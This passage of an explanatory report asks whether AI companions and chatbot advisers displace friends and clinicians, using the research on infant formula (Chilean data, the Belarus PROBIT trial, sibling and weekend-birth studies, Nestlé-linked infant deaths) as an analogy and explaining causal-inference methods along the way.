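# Do AI companions and advisers weaken the people they stand in for? The evidence from infant formula as a guide

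## Infant formula, AI companions and the argument that links them

Infant formula is a manufactured food, usually based on cow's milk, that parents give babies in place of some or all of their breast milk. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker designed it for that. Both stand in for something a person could provide without a product, whether milk or company and comfort. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, known as AI assistants, raise a similar issue about advice, because people now ask them questions they might have asked a doctor, a teacher or a well-informed friend.

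Doctors and economists have spent decades studying whether formula harms babies and whether mothers who use it end up with less milk. Chatbots have been in wide use for only a few years, but they raise a similar worry. They may take time and trust away from friends, teachers and clinicians, who may then become less able or less willing to help. The evidence on formula could help assess that worry, provided the two cases are alike in relevant ways.

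### How formula spread

Before the middle of the nineteenth century, a baby whose mother had died, or could not or would not nurse, often went to a wet nurse, a woman who breastfed another woman's child. *Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power* (Baker, Russ and colleagues, 2021) reports that wet nursing was an organised and regulated profession in some places. Elsewhere, relatives nursed the baby, poor women nursed the babies of rich women, or enslaved women nursed the babies of the households that held them. Some families gave babies animal milk or other liquid foods instead, and many of those babies became malnourished or died.

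The German chemist Justus von Liebig patented the first formula in 1865, drawing on studies of the chemistry of cow's and human milk. By 1869 it was on sale in Europe and the United States. It was a mixture of cow's milk, wheat flour, malt and potassium bicarbonate, and mostly the wealthy bought it. *They Perished in the Cause of Science* (Lieffers, 2024) describes an 1867 controversy that arose after a French obstetrician, Jean-Anne-Henri Depaul, tried the food on four newborns, all of whom died. An early medical text, *On the Hand-feeding of Infants*, nonetheless described one maker's version, mixed with milk and water, as "as perfect a substitute for mother's milk as can be procured".

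At least 27 patented brands of infant food existed by 1883, and wet-nursing declined quickly. *A history of infant feeding* (Stevens, Patrick and Pickler, 2009) describes this change as artificial feeding replacing wet-nursing. Formula therefore replaced wet nurses before it replaced breastfeeding by mothers.

In rich countries, formula use climbed until the baby boom after the Second World War, and breastfeeding fell to historic lows in the 1960s and 1970s. Then birth rates fell, more mothers returned to breastfeeding, and formula sales stalled. From the 1960s, formula companies led by the Swiss firm Nestlé turned to poorer countries, where their marketing provoked a boycott and, in 1981, an international code. Baker and colleagues estimate that world sales still grew from about $1.5 billion in 1978 to $55.6 billion in 2019. The amount sold per child under three rose from 3.5 kilograms a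 year in 2005 to 7.4 in 2019.

The starkest figure from the early part of this expansion comes from Chile, where breastfeeding reportedly fell from 90% of children in 1960 to 10% in 1968, after formula arrived. *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018) repeats the figure from a 1977 paper by Latham. Slow social change would be hard to credit for so large a fall in eight years. But versions of the figure differ. Multinational Monitor's *Corporate Crime & Violence* (1987) gives 95% of one-year-olds breastfeeding thirty years earlier and only 20% of two-month-olds by 1970, which compares children of different ages.

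In *History of breast-feeding in Chile*, Mardones-Santander went through the surveys themselves and came to a quite different view. He looked mainly at exclusive breastfeeding, which means breast milk and no other food or drink. In studies from 1942 to 1977, between 26.7% and 52% of poor urban mothers breastfed exclusively for three months or more, with no visible trend. In most studies, 90 to 100% of mothers started breastfeeding. A rural survey of 1,712 infants in 1969–70 found that half had been exclusively breastfed for at least three months. These numbers are very hard to reconcile with a national rate of 10% in 1968, unless the 10% refers to children well past early infancy.

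Better-off city mothers did breastfeed less, with the rate falling from 40.7% in a 1949 survey to between 12.8% and 28% in three surveys from 1967 to 1976. For the poor majority, Mardones-Santander put the main decline in the 1930s or earlier, when half of Chile's people already lived in cities, and before state health programmes gave out breast-milk substitutes on a large scale. He noted that nobody had investigated the role of formula advertising. His surveys also have weaknesses, since the samples differ in make-up and many rely on mothers' memories. I would not use Chile as proof that formula drove out breastfeeding. The growth of paid work for women could explain the middle-class decline about as well.

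### Companions and assistants

Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi.AI are built for relationships and offer conversation, role-play and a partner that remembers the user. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that people have also formed companion-like relationships with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were not built for that purpose. Whether a chatbot counts as a companion depends as much on how people use it as on what its maker intended, and estimates of how many people have one vary widely with the question asked.

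ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to figures from OpenAI's Adam Fry that ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) relayed in November. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot in the week before a May 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025.

In a US-UK survey, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 reported some experience of AI companionship, which is a high estimate. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but it counts anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a survey that asked about companionship by name, reports 4% for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The age breakdown in Pew's *1 in 5 adults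 under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows how much of this use is by young people.

| Share of US adults who ever use chatbots, February 2026 | All | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To search for information | 42% | 54% | 20% |
| To get medical advice | 20% | 27% | 11% |
| For emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| For companionship | 4% | 7% | 1% |

A fifth of the people in the 27% had turned to a chatbot when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to the 4%. Most of the group (59%) would still rather talk with friends and family, while 11% would rather talk with AI and 27% value both about equally.

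Advice is a much more common use than company. Besides the 20% in the table, 34% of Americans use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, according to a later Pew Research Center report (2026). Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of chatbot users had used one when managing a medical condition, 34% when changing career and 29% when making a major financial decision. If chatbots do displace anyone, on these numbers clinicians and other advisers are more exposed than friends.

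### Displacement and how to measure it

In this report, the *natural input* is what a person supplies without a manufactured product, such as breast milk, company or advice. The *source* is whoever supplies it, such as a mother, friend, teacher or clinician. A product is a *substitute* for the natural input if more of the product goes with less of the natural input, and a *complement* if it goes with more.

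Chatbots can be either substitutes or complements. Rainie and Anderson found that 24% of users rehearse personal encounters with a chatbot beforehand. If rehearsing gives someone the nerve to have a conversation they would otherwise have avoided, the chatbot is a complement. A Replika user interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) called the app "more like a complement than a competition", though she used the word more loosely, to mean that her life had room for both.

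*Displacement* is the fall in the natural input that use of the substitute causes. Its size relative to use is the displacement ratio:

displacement ratio = units of natural input lost ÷ units of substitute used

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot for 60 minutes a day and, because of it, spends 15 fewer minutes with people. The ratio of lost company to chat is 15/60 = 0.25. The other 45 minutes come from something else, perhaps sleep or scrolling. A ratio of 1 means she loses a minute of company for every minute of chat, and 0 means she loses none. The ratio is negative if the chatbot is a complement, meaning that she spends more time with people because of it. It can exceed 1. Someone who skips a two-hour dinner for a half-hour chat has a ratio of 4.

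Formula and chatbots already differ here. A young baby has a limited appetite and takes little besides milk, so formula must largely replace breast milk if it is available. The time an adult spends with a chatbot can come out of many different activities.

The 15 minutes in the example are a loss compared with what the woman would have done without the chatbot. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same person without the product. The cases of three people show how much a product's effect depends on it.

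A widower with no visitors talks to a companion for an hour every evening. He loses no company, so his ratio of company lost to chatbot time is 0. It would be higher if, without the chatbot, boredom would have led him to join a lunch club by spring. A teenager spends the same hour on a chatbot and stops making a 45-minute call to a friend, so her ratio is 45/60 = 0.75. The friend also loses the call, without having chosen the product. A parent who gives up an hour of television for the chatbot replaces one manufactured product with another, so the ratio is 0 unless the family used to watch together and talk.

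Infant feeding has its own versions of all three. A baby with neither a mother nor a wet nurse lost no breast milk to formula, but a baby whose mother would have nursed did. In the third case, cow's milk replaced gruel. Mardones-Santander writes that Chilean mothers with little or no milk had been giving their babies cereal flours, with serious effects on the babies' health.

Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how many chatbot users resemble the widower. Of 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support, about 74% said they would have someone else to talk to if they lost the chatbot, and 17% said they would have no one. People who have someone to talk to may not do so, which is why the 74% is better read as the share for whom the chatbot could displace human conversation.

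Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, and comparing users with non-users can be badly misleading. Suppose people who chat with a companion for an hour a day spend 90 minutes a day with others, and people without one spend 150. Dividing the 60-minute gap by the 60 minutes of use gives a ratio of 1. But if the users were already more isolated and would have spent only 105 minutes with people anyway, the companion reduced that time by 15 minutes, and the ratio is 0.25 again. The other 45 minutes of the gap are *selection*, meaning differences between users and non-users that existed before use.

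Selection affects formula studies for the same reason. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues list reasons mothers choose formula, including paid work, depression, poverty, HIV infection and a belief that they have too little milk. Several of these could affect a child's health whatever the child drinks.

The standard remedy is a *randomised trial*, in which researchers decide by lottery who gets the product, or who gives it up. Because the choice doesn't depend on loneliness or poverty, the two groups start out alike on average in a large enough trial, and the group without the product shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it. The trial measures only an average effect, though. A ratio of 0.25 could mean that everyone lost 15 minutes, or that one person in four lost a whole hour. Where a lottery is impractical, researchers look for a comparison that comes close to one.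 Anttila-Hughes and colleagues, for instance, compared children of the same mother born before and after Nestlé entered a country's market.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the case against AI companions and advisers, as the formula record might support it, comes to four claims:

1. The product displaces the natural input.
2. The source weakens because people use it less.
3. Users end up worse off than they would have been without the product.
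4. What holds for formula on these points holds for AI.

The second premise concerns *source weakening*, a lasting fall in a source's ability or willingness to supply. It makes displacement more serious because the loss can outlast use of the product and affect people who never used it. If the teenager drops her chatbot after a year and her friend no longer picks up, she loses future calls as well as those she missed that year.

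Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The first is false for the widower but looks more plausible for the young adults with AI partners in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026). One said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and others spent more time with companions at the expense of friends. The study proposes that companions compete for attention, and that an always available, accommodating partner may make the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile. It interviewed people already in such relationships, so it shows that displacement can happen but not how often.

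The second premise can be false even when the first is true. The teenager's friend may ring someone else and be just as good a friend a year later. A clinician who gets fewer trivial questions may have more time for hard ones. For formula, the premise has a physical basis, since milk production responds to how much milk the baby takes. Friendship has no such mechanism, but unlike in nursing, each friend is a source for the other. If an AI companion makes its user less patient with people, the user has weakened as a source, and their friends get less from the friendship.

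The third premise is about the user's welfare, and it can be true without the first two, or false even if they hold. The widower who acts on bad medical advice from his chatbot is worse off even if he has lost no visitors. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) considers companions that might one day offer healthier relationships than humans can, and their users might gain even as their human relationships suffered. Formula may have done harm that owed little to displacement. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues attribute deaths to it in households with unclean water, but found no rise in deaths in other households.

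The fourth premise extends the other three from formula to AI. It could be false even if all three were true of formula, because a mother's milk supply, a friend's willingness to listen and a profession's skills respond to disuse in different ways and over very different lengths of time. If it is false, the first three might still be true of AI, but showing that would require evidence about AI.

Critics of AI companions more often compare them to snacks or junk food. *Social Snacks* (Ye, 2026) draws on interviews by the research institute Data & Society with people who use chatbots for emotional support. One, Trevor, joked that twenty dollars a month was a good price for a "diet girlfriend". Another, Ariel, thought a chatbot could be engineered to make people want more of it, as junk food can. Ye thinks companions offer a taste of connection without the nourishment, but grants that for many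 users the alternative is isolation.

The food comparison works well for the quality of the product and the incentives of whoever sells it. It works less well for the source, because an apple tree doesn't bear less fruit when people eat crisps instead. Ye comes nearest to this point when she discusses family dinners, which depend on other people turning up and may stop if enough of them eat alone. With formula, researchers can measure the effect on the source, because a mother's milk supply responds to use. They have also tried for decades to separate the effects of formula from the circumstances of the families who chose it.

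## Whether formula-fed children do worse, and why studies disagree

On most outcomes researchers have measured, formula-fed children do worse than breastfed ones. They have more infections in infancy, are more often obese at school age, and score lower on intelligence tests. *Breastfeeding during infancy and neurocognitive function in adolescence* (Yang, Martin and colleagues, 2018) cites a pooled analysis of 17 observational studies, in which researchers record how mothers feed their babies without trying to influence them. In that analysis, breastfed children scored 3.4 IQ points higher. *Is breast truly best?* (Colen and Ramey, 2014) reports that 17.4% of bottle-fed children aged 4 to 14 in American survey data were obese, compared with 11.9% of breastfed children, and that the breastfed children scored ten points higher on a vocabulary test. Many researchers also suspect that breastfeeding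 strengthens the bond between mother and child.

If formula caused these gaps, the argument's third premise, that users end up worse off than they would have been without the product, would hold for formula. But mothers who breastfeed also differ from those who use formula. In the United States in 2018, 72% of babies whose mothers had graduated from college were still having breast milk at six months, against 45% of babies whose mothers had not finished high school, according to *Breastfeeding and Child Development* (Fitzsimons and Vera-Hernández, 2021). Breastfed babies also tend to have richer parents, better access to health care and safer neighbourhoods. These advantages would raise test scores and lower obesity however the babies were fed. Poor health can also be a cause of formula feeding rather than a result, because premature or sickly babies often struggle to nurse.

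Researchers adjust for measured differences between families, such as income and schooling, but surveys rarely record everything that makes one household healthier than another. Another approach is to compare places where breastfeeding follows social class differently. Yang and colleagues mention one such comparison, between a British and a Brazilian group of children. Breastfed children had higher IQs in both groups, which is hard to explain by class alone.

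### Advice changes who follows it

The social pattern has also changed over time. The economist Emily Oster, in *What the Data Actually Says About Breastfeeding*, traces the current pattern to public health campaigns since the 1970s, to which richer and better-educated women responded most readily.

Oster (2019), in *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors*, measured how much a change in advice can distort later research. Her main case was vitamin E. Two prominent studies in 1993 linked the supplement to less heart disease, and in 2004 a pooled analysis of randomised trials suggested that it might raise the risk of death. Americans took more of it after the 1993 studies and less after the 2004 analysis. Before 1993, people who took vitamin E were 0.7 percentage points less likely to smoke than people who didn't. The difference grew to 4 points between 1993 and 2004, then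 fell to 1.6.

The apparent benefit of vitamin E rose and fell with the advice about taking it. In a long-running survey of American nurses, those taking it before 1993 had a 10% lower risk of dying over the next two years. The figure was 25% between 1993 and 2004, when the advice was favourable, and about 10% afterwards. The pill presumably had the same effect on the body throughout, so Oster attributes the swing to changes in who took it. Adjusting for smoking and existing illnesses hardly altered the pattern. She can't rule out that people who started after 1993 really did benefit more than earlier users.

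A treatment that does nothing can come to look beneficial this way. About one in twenty studies of it will find a significant effect by chance alone. If such a study leads to official advice, health-conscious people follow it, and later studies find that people who use the treatment are healthier. Oster's data cover vitamins and diet, not infant feeding. But officials have encouraged breastfeeding for decades, so the gap between breastfed and formula-fed children may well reflect more selection in recent data than in data from the 1960s. The same could happen with chatbots if doctors or schools began to recommend them or warn against them.

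### The Belarus trial

Researchers can't order mothers to use formula, but they can choose at random who gets help with breastfeeding. Michael Kramer of McGill University and his colleagues did this in Belarus in the Promotion of Breastfeeding Intervention Trial (PROBIT). It is still the only large randomised trial of breastfeeding. Between June 1996 and December 1997 it enrolled 17,046 mothers and their babies, all healthy, full-term singletons who weighed at least 2.5 kilograms at birth.

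The programme changed how a whole maternity ward worked, so the researchers randomised hospitals instead of mothers. They matched 31 maternity hospitals, with their attached clinics, by region, urban or rural setting, number of births and how many mothers were breastfeeding when they went home. They then used random numbers to divide the matched hospitals into two sets, and a coin toss at a public meeting of the investigators decided which set would get the programme. Sixteen hospitals got it and fifteen carried on as before.

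*Causal effects of breastfeeding promotion on child health* (Brenøe, Stearns and Martin, 2026) reports that staff in hospitals that carried on as before routinely separated newborns from their mothers, delayed the first breastfeed, fed babies by the clock, gave them water and formula, and advised mothers to start solid food early. In the programme hospitals, staff helped mothers to breastfeed within half an hour of a normal birth and were supposed to keep mother and baby together day and night. Babies got only breast milk, whenever they wanted it, unless there was a medical reason for something else. The head obstetrician and paediatrician at each hospital took an 18-hour course and then organised training for the rest of the staff. Mothers stayed in hospital for six or seven days after a normal birth, so the ward routine had time to make a difference. Mothers also had three years of maternity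 leave.

The programme greatly increased breastfeeding. At three months, 43.3% of mothers in the programme group were breastfeeding exclusively, against 6.4% in the control group. At twelve months, 19.7% were still giving some breast milk, against 11.4%. The trial's first report, *Promotion of Breastfeeding Intervention Trial (PROBIT)* (2001), also compares the babies' health in their first year. In the programme group, 9.1% had at least one gut infection, compared with 13.2% in the control group, and 3.3% had eczema, compared with 6.3%. Rates of repeated respiratory infections were nearly the same, at 39.2% and 39.4%.

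Brenøe and colleagues reanalysed 30 of the hospitals with a statistical method suited to small numbers of randomised groups. They also found less illness in the programme group, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The fall in gut infections is still plausible because breast milk contains antibodies, but its exact size is uncertain.

On weight, the trial contradicts the observational studies. Babies in the programme group were about 0.10 standard deviations (SD) heavier than the others in their first six months, and at 16 they were still 0.04 SD heavier. They were no more or less likely to be overweight. If breast milk protected children from obesity nearly as much as the American survey suggests, the trial should have shown it over sixteen years of follow-up. When the children were six, Kramer's team found no reduction in behaviour problems, and Brenøe and colleagues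 found no good evidence of an effect on social and emotional skills.

### From the programme to the milk

All of these results compare hospitals by the group the lottery assigned them to, whether or not each mother did what the staff encouraged. The difference between the groups is called the *intention-to-treat effect*, and for gut infections it is 13.2 − 9.1 = 4.1 percentage points. A health ministry needs this number to decide whether to adopt the programme. But the number doesn't measure what exclusive breastfeeding would do for a particular mother's baby, because most mothers in the programme group were not breastfeeding exclusively at three months, and a few would have done so without the programme.

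The usual way to get from one number to the other is to divide the effect on infections by the effect on feeding:

(13.2 − 9.1) ÷ (43.3 − 6.4) = 4.1 ÷ 36.9 ≈ 0.11

The programme moved about 37 in every 100 mothers to exclusive breastfeeding, and about four fewer babies in every 100 had a gut infection. If the programme did nothing for the babies of the other 63 mothers, the whole reduction came from the babies of the 37. That is about 11 fewer babies with a gut infection for every 100 mothers whom the programme moved to exclusive breastfeeding. The trial's margin of error is wide, and the same calculation with its upper and lower limits gives anything from about 3 to about 20.

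The calculation is valid only if the programme prevented infections solely through exclusive breastfeeding, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. PROBIT probably breaks this condition to some extent. The programme led some mothers to partly breastfeed for longer, which could help a baby who never counted as exclusively breastfed. It also kept newborns beside their mothers and retrained the paediatricians who looked after them later. If one of the four percentage points came from changes like these, the answer would be 3.1 ÷ 36.9, or about 8 babies in 100. Most of the side effects one can think of would help the baby, so 11 is more likely to be too high than too low.

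*Prospective associations of parental smoking, alcohol use, marital status, maternal satisfaction* (Wade, Skugarevsky and colleagues, 2014) also reports that mothers could enter the trial only if they had already started breastfeeding. About 60% of those in the control group were still giving at least some breast milk at three months. PROBIT therefore compares more breastfeeding with less. It included no babies fed only formula from the first day, and the difference between them and exclusively breastfed babies could be larger than any the trial measured.

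Wade and colleagues also report predominant breastfeeding, which allows drinks such as water and juice alongside breast milk. At three months the rate was 51.9% in the programme group and 28.3% in the control group. These figures must include the exclusive breastfeeders, because otherwise the exclusive and predominant groups would add up to more mothers than were still breastfeeding. Subtracting the exclusive breastfeeders leaves 8.6% of programme mothers and 21.9% of control mothers who gave breast milk plus other drinks. So about 13 points of the 37-point gap in exclusive breastfeeding represent mothers who, without the programme, would still have fed their babies mainly breast milk, but with some water or juice.

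### What the extra milk replaced

Brenøe and colleagues used reports that mothers gave at each check-up in the first year, listing everything the baby had drunk in the previous 24 hours. Babies in the programme group breastfed about 1.7 more times a day in the first three months and had about 428 more breastfeeds over the year, an increase of 50%. They also had about 1.4 fewer drinks of water a day and 0.7 fewer of juice and other liquids. Each extra breastfeed in the early months replaced a little more than one drink of water or juice.

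The programme reduced formula feeds by less than feeds of water or juice. Formula was on sale in Belarus, but feeding a baby only formula cost nearly 20% of an average monthly salary, compared with about 2.5% of median monthly income in the United States. But the programme cut babies' calories from formula by ten times as much as their calories from juice, because juice has few calories and water has none. Which drink breast milk replaced most therefore depends on the unit, which is a general problem with displacement ratios. Comparing hours with a chatbot to hours with friends has the same problem, because an hour of small talk differs from an hour of help in a crisis about as much as water differs from formula.

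From these figures, Brenøe and colleagues argue that babies in the programme group grew faster because their diet was richer. They attribute 78% of the weight gain at three months to extra calories and almost none to less illness. The 78% calls for some caution because nobody measured how much breast milk the babies drank. The researchers estimated it as the recommended intake for a baby of that weight, minus whatever else the baby had consumed. This method automatically assigns more calories to heavier babies, and those calories then appear to explain the extra weight.

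Whether or not that estimate is right, what a baby gains from breast milk depends on what the baby would otherwise have drunk. Mothers in Belarus who breastfed less would often give their babies water or juice, whereas mothers in Chicago would nearly always give formula. Brenøe and colleagues think that the effect on weight in Belarus may be the most that such a programme could achieve, and that it might vanish where good formula is the usual alternative.

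### Brothers and sisters fed differently

Some mothers breastfeed one child and not another. Comparing these siblings controls for what they share, including their parents' education, the neighbourhood and most of the family's habits. Reilly and Evenhouse (2005), in *Improved estimates of the benefits of breastfeeding using sibling comparisons*, did this with an American survey of 16,903 adolescents that included 2,734 pairs of siblings, using 15 measures of physical health, emotional health and cognitive ability. Breastfeeding was linked to better results on many of these measures when they compared children from different families. Nearly all of the links stopped being statistically significant when they compared siblings, and only the link with cognitive ability clearly remained.

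Their information on feeding came from mothers looking back a decade or more. Colen and Ramey had better records, because the mothers in their survey reported how they had fed a child within about two years of the birth. Of 8,237 children, 1,773 had a sibling whose mother had fed them differently. Before any adjustment, the results looked like this:

| | All children: breastfed | All children: not breastfed | Differently fed siblings: breastfed | Differently fed siblings: not breastfed |
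| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obese | 11.9% | 17.4% | 16.4% | 18.1% |
| Has asthma | 7.9% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Hyperactivity score (lower is better) | 101.8 | 104.7 | 103.0 | 103.8 |
| Maths score | 106.9 | 100.1 | 102.4 | 101.1 |
| Attachment to parent | 19.9 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 19.5 |

When Colen and Ramey compared all the children in their study, using a full set of controls, breastfed children did better on ten of the eleven outcomes, the exception being asthma. When they compared siblings, the link with breastfeeding shrank by 66% for body mass index, 69% for maths, 57% for reading and 78% for vocabulary. According to the paper's summary, one of the eleven links remained statistically significant in the sibling comparison, but according to its main text, none did.

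Sibling studies have their own problems. A mother has a reason for feeding two children differently. The reasons Colen and Ramey could think of all favour the breastfed child, such as a brother who was premature and went on to formula, so they treat the gaps that remain as upper limits on the benefit of breastfeeding. But their study could also have missed a real benefit. They counted a child as breastfed after any breastfeeding, so a sibling who nursed for a week is grouped with one who nursed for a year, which would hide a benefit that takes months to build up. The survey also has far fewer differently fed siblings than children overall, and in a smaller sample a real but modest effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Still, the sibling results make it very unlikely that formula causes most of the gaps seen between families.

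### Intelligence

The better-designed studies disagree about cognitive ability. In Belarus, paediatricians tested the children at six and a half. Those in the programme group scored 7.5 points higher on verbal IQ (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 14.3) and 5.9 points higher on full IQ, but the interval for full IQ included zero.

The verbal result is too large to believe. Only 37 mothers in 100 changed to exclusive breastfeeding, so dividing the 7.5-point difference by 0.369, as was done for infections, gives an effect of about 20 points of verbal IQ. That is six times the gap in the observational studies, which selection should have inflated. The most likely explanation is that the paediatricians who gave the tests knew which group their clinic was in, because they had delivered part of the programme. Differences between clinics also accounted for 31% of the variation in scores, which suggests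 that scores depended heavily on who gave the test.

Yang and colleagues tested the children again at 16. This time 13,427 of them took a computer test alone in a room, and differences between clinics accounted for only 1 to 3% of the variation in scores. The two groups had almost the same overall score. Of the seven abilities tested, verbal function was 1.4 points higher in the programme group (0.3 to 2.5) and memory was 1.2 points higher, with an interval that barely excluded zero. Based on the programme's effect on verbal function, the estimated effect of breastfeeding exclusively for at least three months was 3.5 points.

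Because the trial tested seven abilities, one or two small differences could appear by chance. Yang and colleagues give the verbal result some weight because it matches the pattern at age six and a half, though the earlier testing may have been biased. Oster reads the same trial as showing no effect on IQ. A benefit of a point or two in one ability and none overall would fit both readings.

One trial compared the milks themselves by giving 502 premature babies donated breast milk, standard formula or an enriched formula for premature infants. Yang and colleagues report that babies on the enriched formula developed better than those on standard formula, and no differently from those on breast milk. These results may not apply to other babies, but they suggest that the quality of the formula can matter as much as the choice between formula and breast milk.

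Fitzsimons and Vera-Hernández used the day of the week on which British mothers gave birth as a lottery for feeding help. Around 2000, midwives and nurses helped mothers with feeding as part of their daily duties, but hospitals cut back on that help at weekends, when staff cost more. Mothers typically went home after about two days, so a woman who gave birth on a Friday got less help than one who gave birth on a Monday. In a 2007 survey of mothers with little education, 81% of those who gave birth on a Monday said they had received consistent advice about feeding. The figure was 9.5 percentage points lower for Friday births. Better-educated mothers showed no such pattern.

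Among 5,809 children of mothers with little education, those whose hospital stay fell entirely at the weekend were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be breastfed for at least 90 days, and had slightly lower cognitive scores up to age seven. The researchers estimated from this that 90 days of breastfeeding raises a child's cognitive score by 0.46 SD, or about 7 IQ points. An adjusted comparison of breastfed and other children in the same data gives only 0.06 SD. The researchers found no effect on health, and their estimate for behaviour was too imprecise to interpret.

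This is the *instrumental-variable* method. It uses the same division as in Belarus, with the day of birth in place of the coin toss. The result is more sensitive to error, because weekend birth changed how only about 4 mothers in 100 fed their babies, compared with 37 in 100 for the Belarus programme. An effect of half a standard deviation (SD) therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.02 SD, or 0.3 of an IQ point, between weekend and weekday babies. Dividing by 0.039 multiplies that difference, and any error in it, by about 26. If weekend babies differed in some other way that lowered their scores by just 0.01 SD, the estimated benefit of breastfeeding would rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

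Oster makes this criticism of the weekend study in *Will Breastfeeding Really Make My Baby Smarter?*, replying to a reader worried by its findings. She calls the effect implausible because even studies that should exaggerate the benefit usually find a gain of only 1 or 2 IQ points. She suspects that some groups of women are slightly more likely to give birth at weekends, and that the weak link between the day of birth and breastfeeding magnifies the small bias this creates. She cites F-statistics of 3 to 4 as evidence that the link is weak; a common rule of thumb is that they should be at least 10. Those figures come from the version of the analysis that uses the exact hour of birth. The main version, which uses exposure to the weekend, has F-statistics of roughly 6 to 9, also below 10.

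The researchers had anticipated some of this. Mothers' characteristics hardly differed with the time of birth. Induced labour was the clearest exception, and the result held without those births. Among better-educated mothers, whose breastfeeding didn't fall at weekends, the timing of birth had no significant relation to test scores, as one would expect if breastfeeding were the only link. In the researchers' simulations, their method if anything understated large effects. But the simulations test whether the weak link between birth timing and breastfeeding distorts the estimate, and don't address Oster's suspicion that birth timing isn't quite random. The precision of the 0.46 also comes partly from the curve the researchers fitted. With a straight line the estimate is 0.50, but its standard error is 0.62, so the true effect could be zero, negative or very large.

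| Source of estimate | What it compares | Verbal or general score, in IQ points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled observational studies | Breastfed with other children | 3.4 | 2.3 to 4.6 |
| PROBIT at 6½ (verbal) | Programme with control hospitals | 7.5 | 0.8 to 14.3 |
| PROBIT at 16 (verbal) | Programme with control hospitals | 1.4 | 0.3 to 2.5 |
| PROBIT at 16 (verbal) | Exclusive breastfeeding for 3 months or more with less | 3.5 | 0.9 to 6.1 |
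| British births, plain comparison | Breastfeeding for 90 days or more with less | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| British births, weekend method | Breastfeeding for 90 days or more with less | 7.0 | 1.7 to 12.2 |

The two large estimates are also the most obviously open to error. In Belarus the testers knew which group each child was in, and the British estimate relies on a tiny shift in feeding. The best guess is a small verbal benefit from breastfeeding. Even if the effect in the British data is real, it might be partly due to the formula of the time. Breast milk contains two fatty acids that the brain uses in large amounts, and neither of the two big British producers added them to formula before August 2001. Only 11% of the children in the study were born that late.

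### Bonding

Bonding is the outcome in formula research closest to companionship, and there is much less evidence on it than on infections or IQ. Breastfeeding might strengthen bonding because it brings skin contact several times a day and sets off hormonal changes in the mother that may reduce stress and depression. But mothers who are calm, well supported and already close to their babies may also find it easier to keep breastfeeding, so a simple comparison could show a link even if breastfeeding had no effect on bonding.

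Colen and Ramey measured attachment using mothers' answers to seven questions about children aged 4 to 7, such as whether the child was hard to soothe or became upset when the mother left. Breastfed children scored better in comparisons across families, with controls. Among differently fed siblings, the raw averages were 19.7 and 19.5, a gap that chance could easily produce. Fitzsimons and Vera-Hernández detected no effect of breastfeeding on warmth or conflict between mother and child at age three, or on the mother's mental health, but their estimates are imprecise and share the weakness of the weekend method.

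PROBIT had the strongest design, but it measured the child's behaviour and emotional skills rather than the bond itself. Its programme encouraged breastfeeding, promoted skin contact and kept mother and baby together, all of which could have brought them closer, yet the children's social and emotional skills at six were much the same as in the control group. However, most control mothers had also breastfed for a while, so the difference in breastfeeding between the groups was modest. A 2025 systematic review of trials of skin contact straight after birth, by Moore and colleagues and summarised by Brenøe and colleagues, found consistent benefits for starting breastfeeding but limited evidence of lasting effects on growth. This leaves open whether skin contact affects attachment.

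The causal evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that formula damages the bond, though it could miss a small effect. These studies also compare two ways for a person to feed a child, and a parent who gives a bottle still holds the baby, looks at it and responds to it. An AI companion can replace the other person in a conversation, so the bottle-feeding results give little reason to be reassured about AI companions.

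## Unclean water and the conditions under which a substitute does harm

The Belarus trial, the sibling comparisons and the weekend study all took place in countries where most parents could mix formula with safe water. Nestlé and its rivals also sold formula to families who drew their water from rivers and open wells. Bacteria in such water can give a small baby diarrhoea severe enough to cause fatal dehydration. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues tried to measure how many more babies died once formula went on sale in poorer countries.

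### Deaths before and after Nestlé arrived

To find out when formula reached each country, the researchers used Nestlé's annual reports to investors from 1966 to 2018, which list the countries where the company imported or made each type of product. They noted the first year each country appeared under the heading that covered infant formula. Other companies sold formula too, but Nestlé usually arrived before its rivals or at about the same time.

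The data on deaths come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask women aged 15 to 49 in poorer countries to list all their children, with dates of birth and the age at death of any who died. The researchers counted every death up to 12 months of age. Their sample has 2.62 million births in 38 countries. Nestlé entered 18 of these countries during the period, from Zambia in 1969 to Angola in 2012, and the other 20 serve as a comparison.

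The method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 babies die just before Nestlé enters a country and 75 of every 1,000 die afterwards. Deaths have fallen, so formula looks harmless. But suppose that over the same years deaths in countries without Nestlé fell from 80 to 60, perhaps because of vaccines. The estimate is then

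(75 − 80) − (60 − 80) = 15

or 15 more deaths per 1,000 than if the first country had followed the trend elsewhere.

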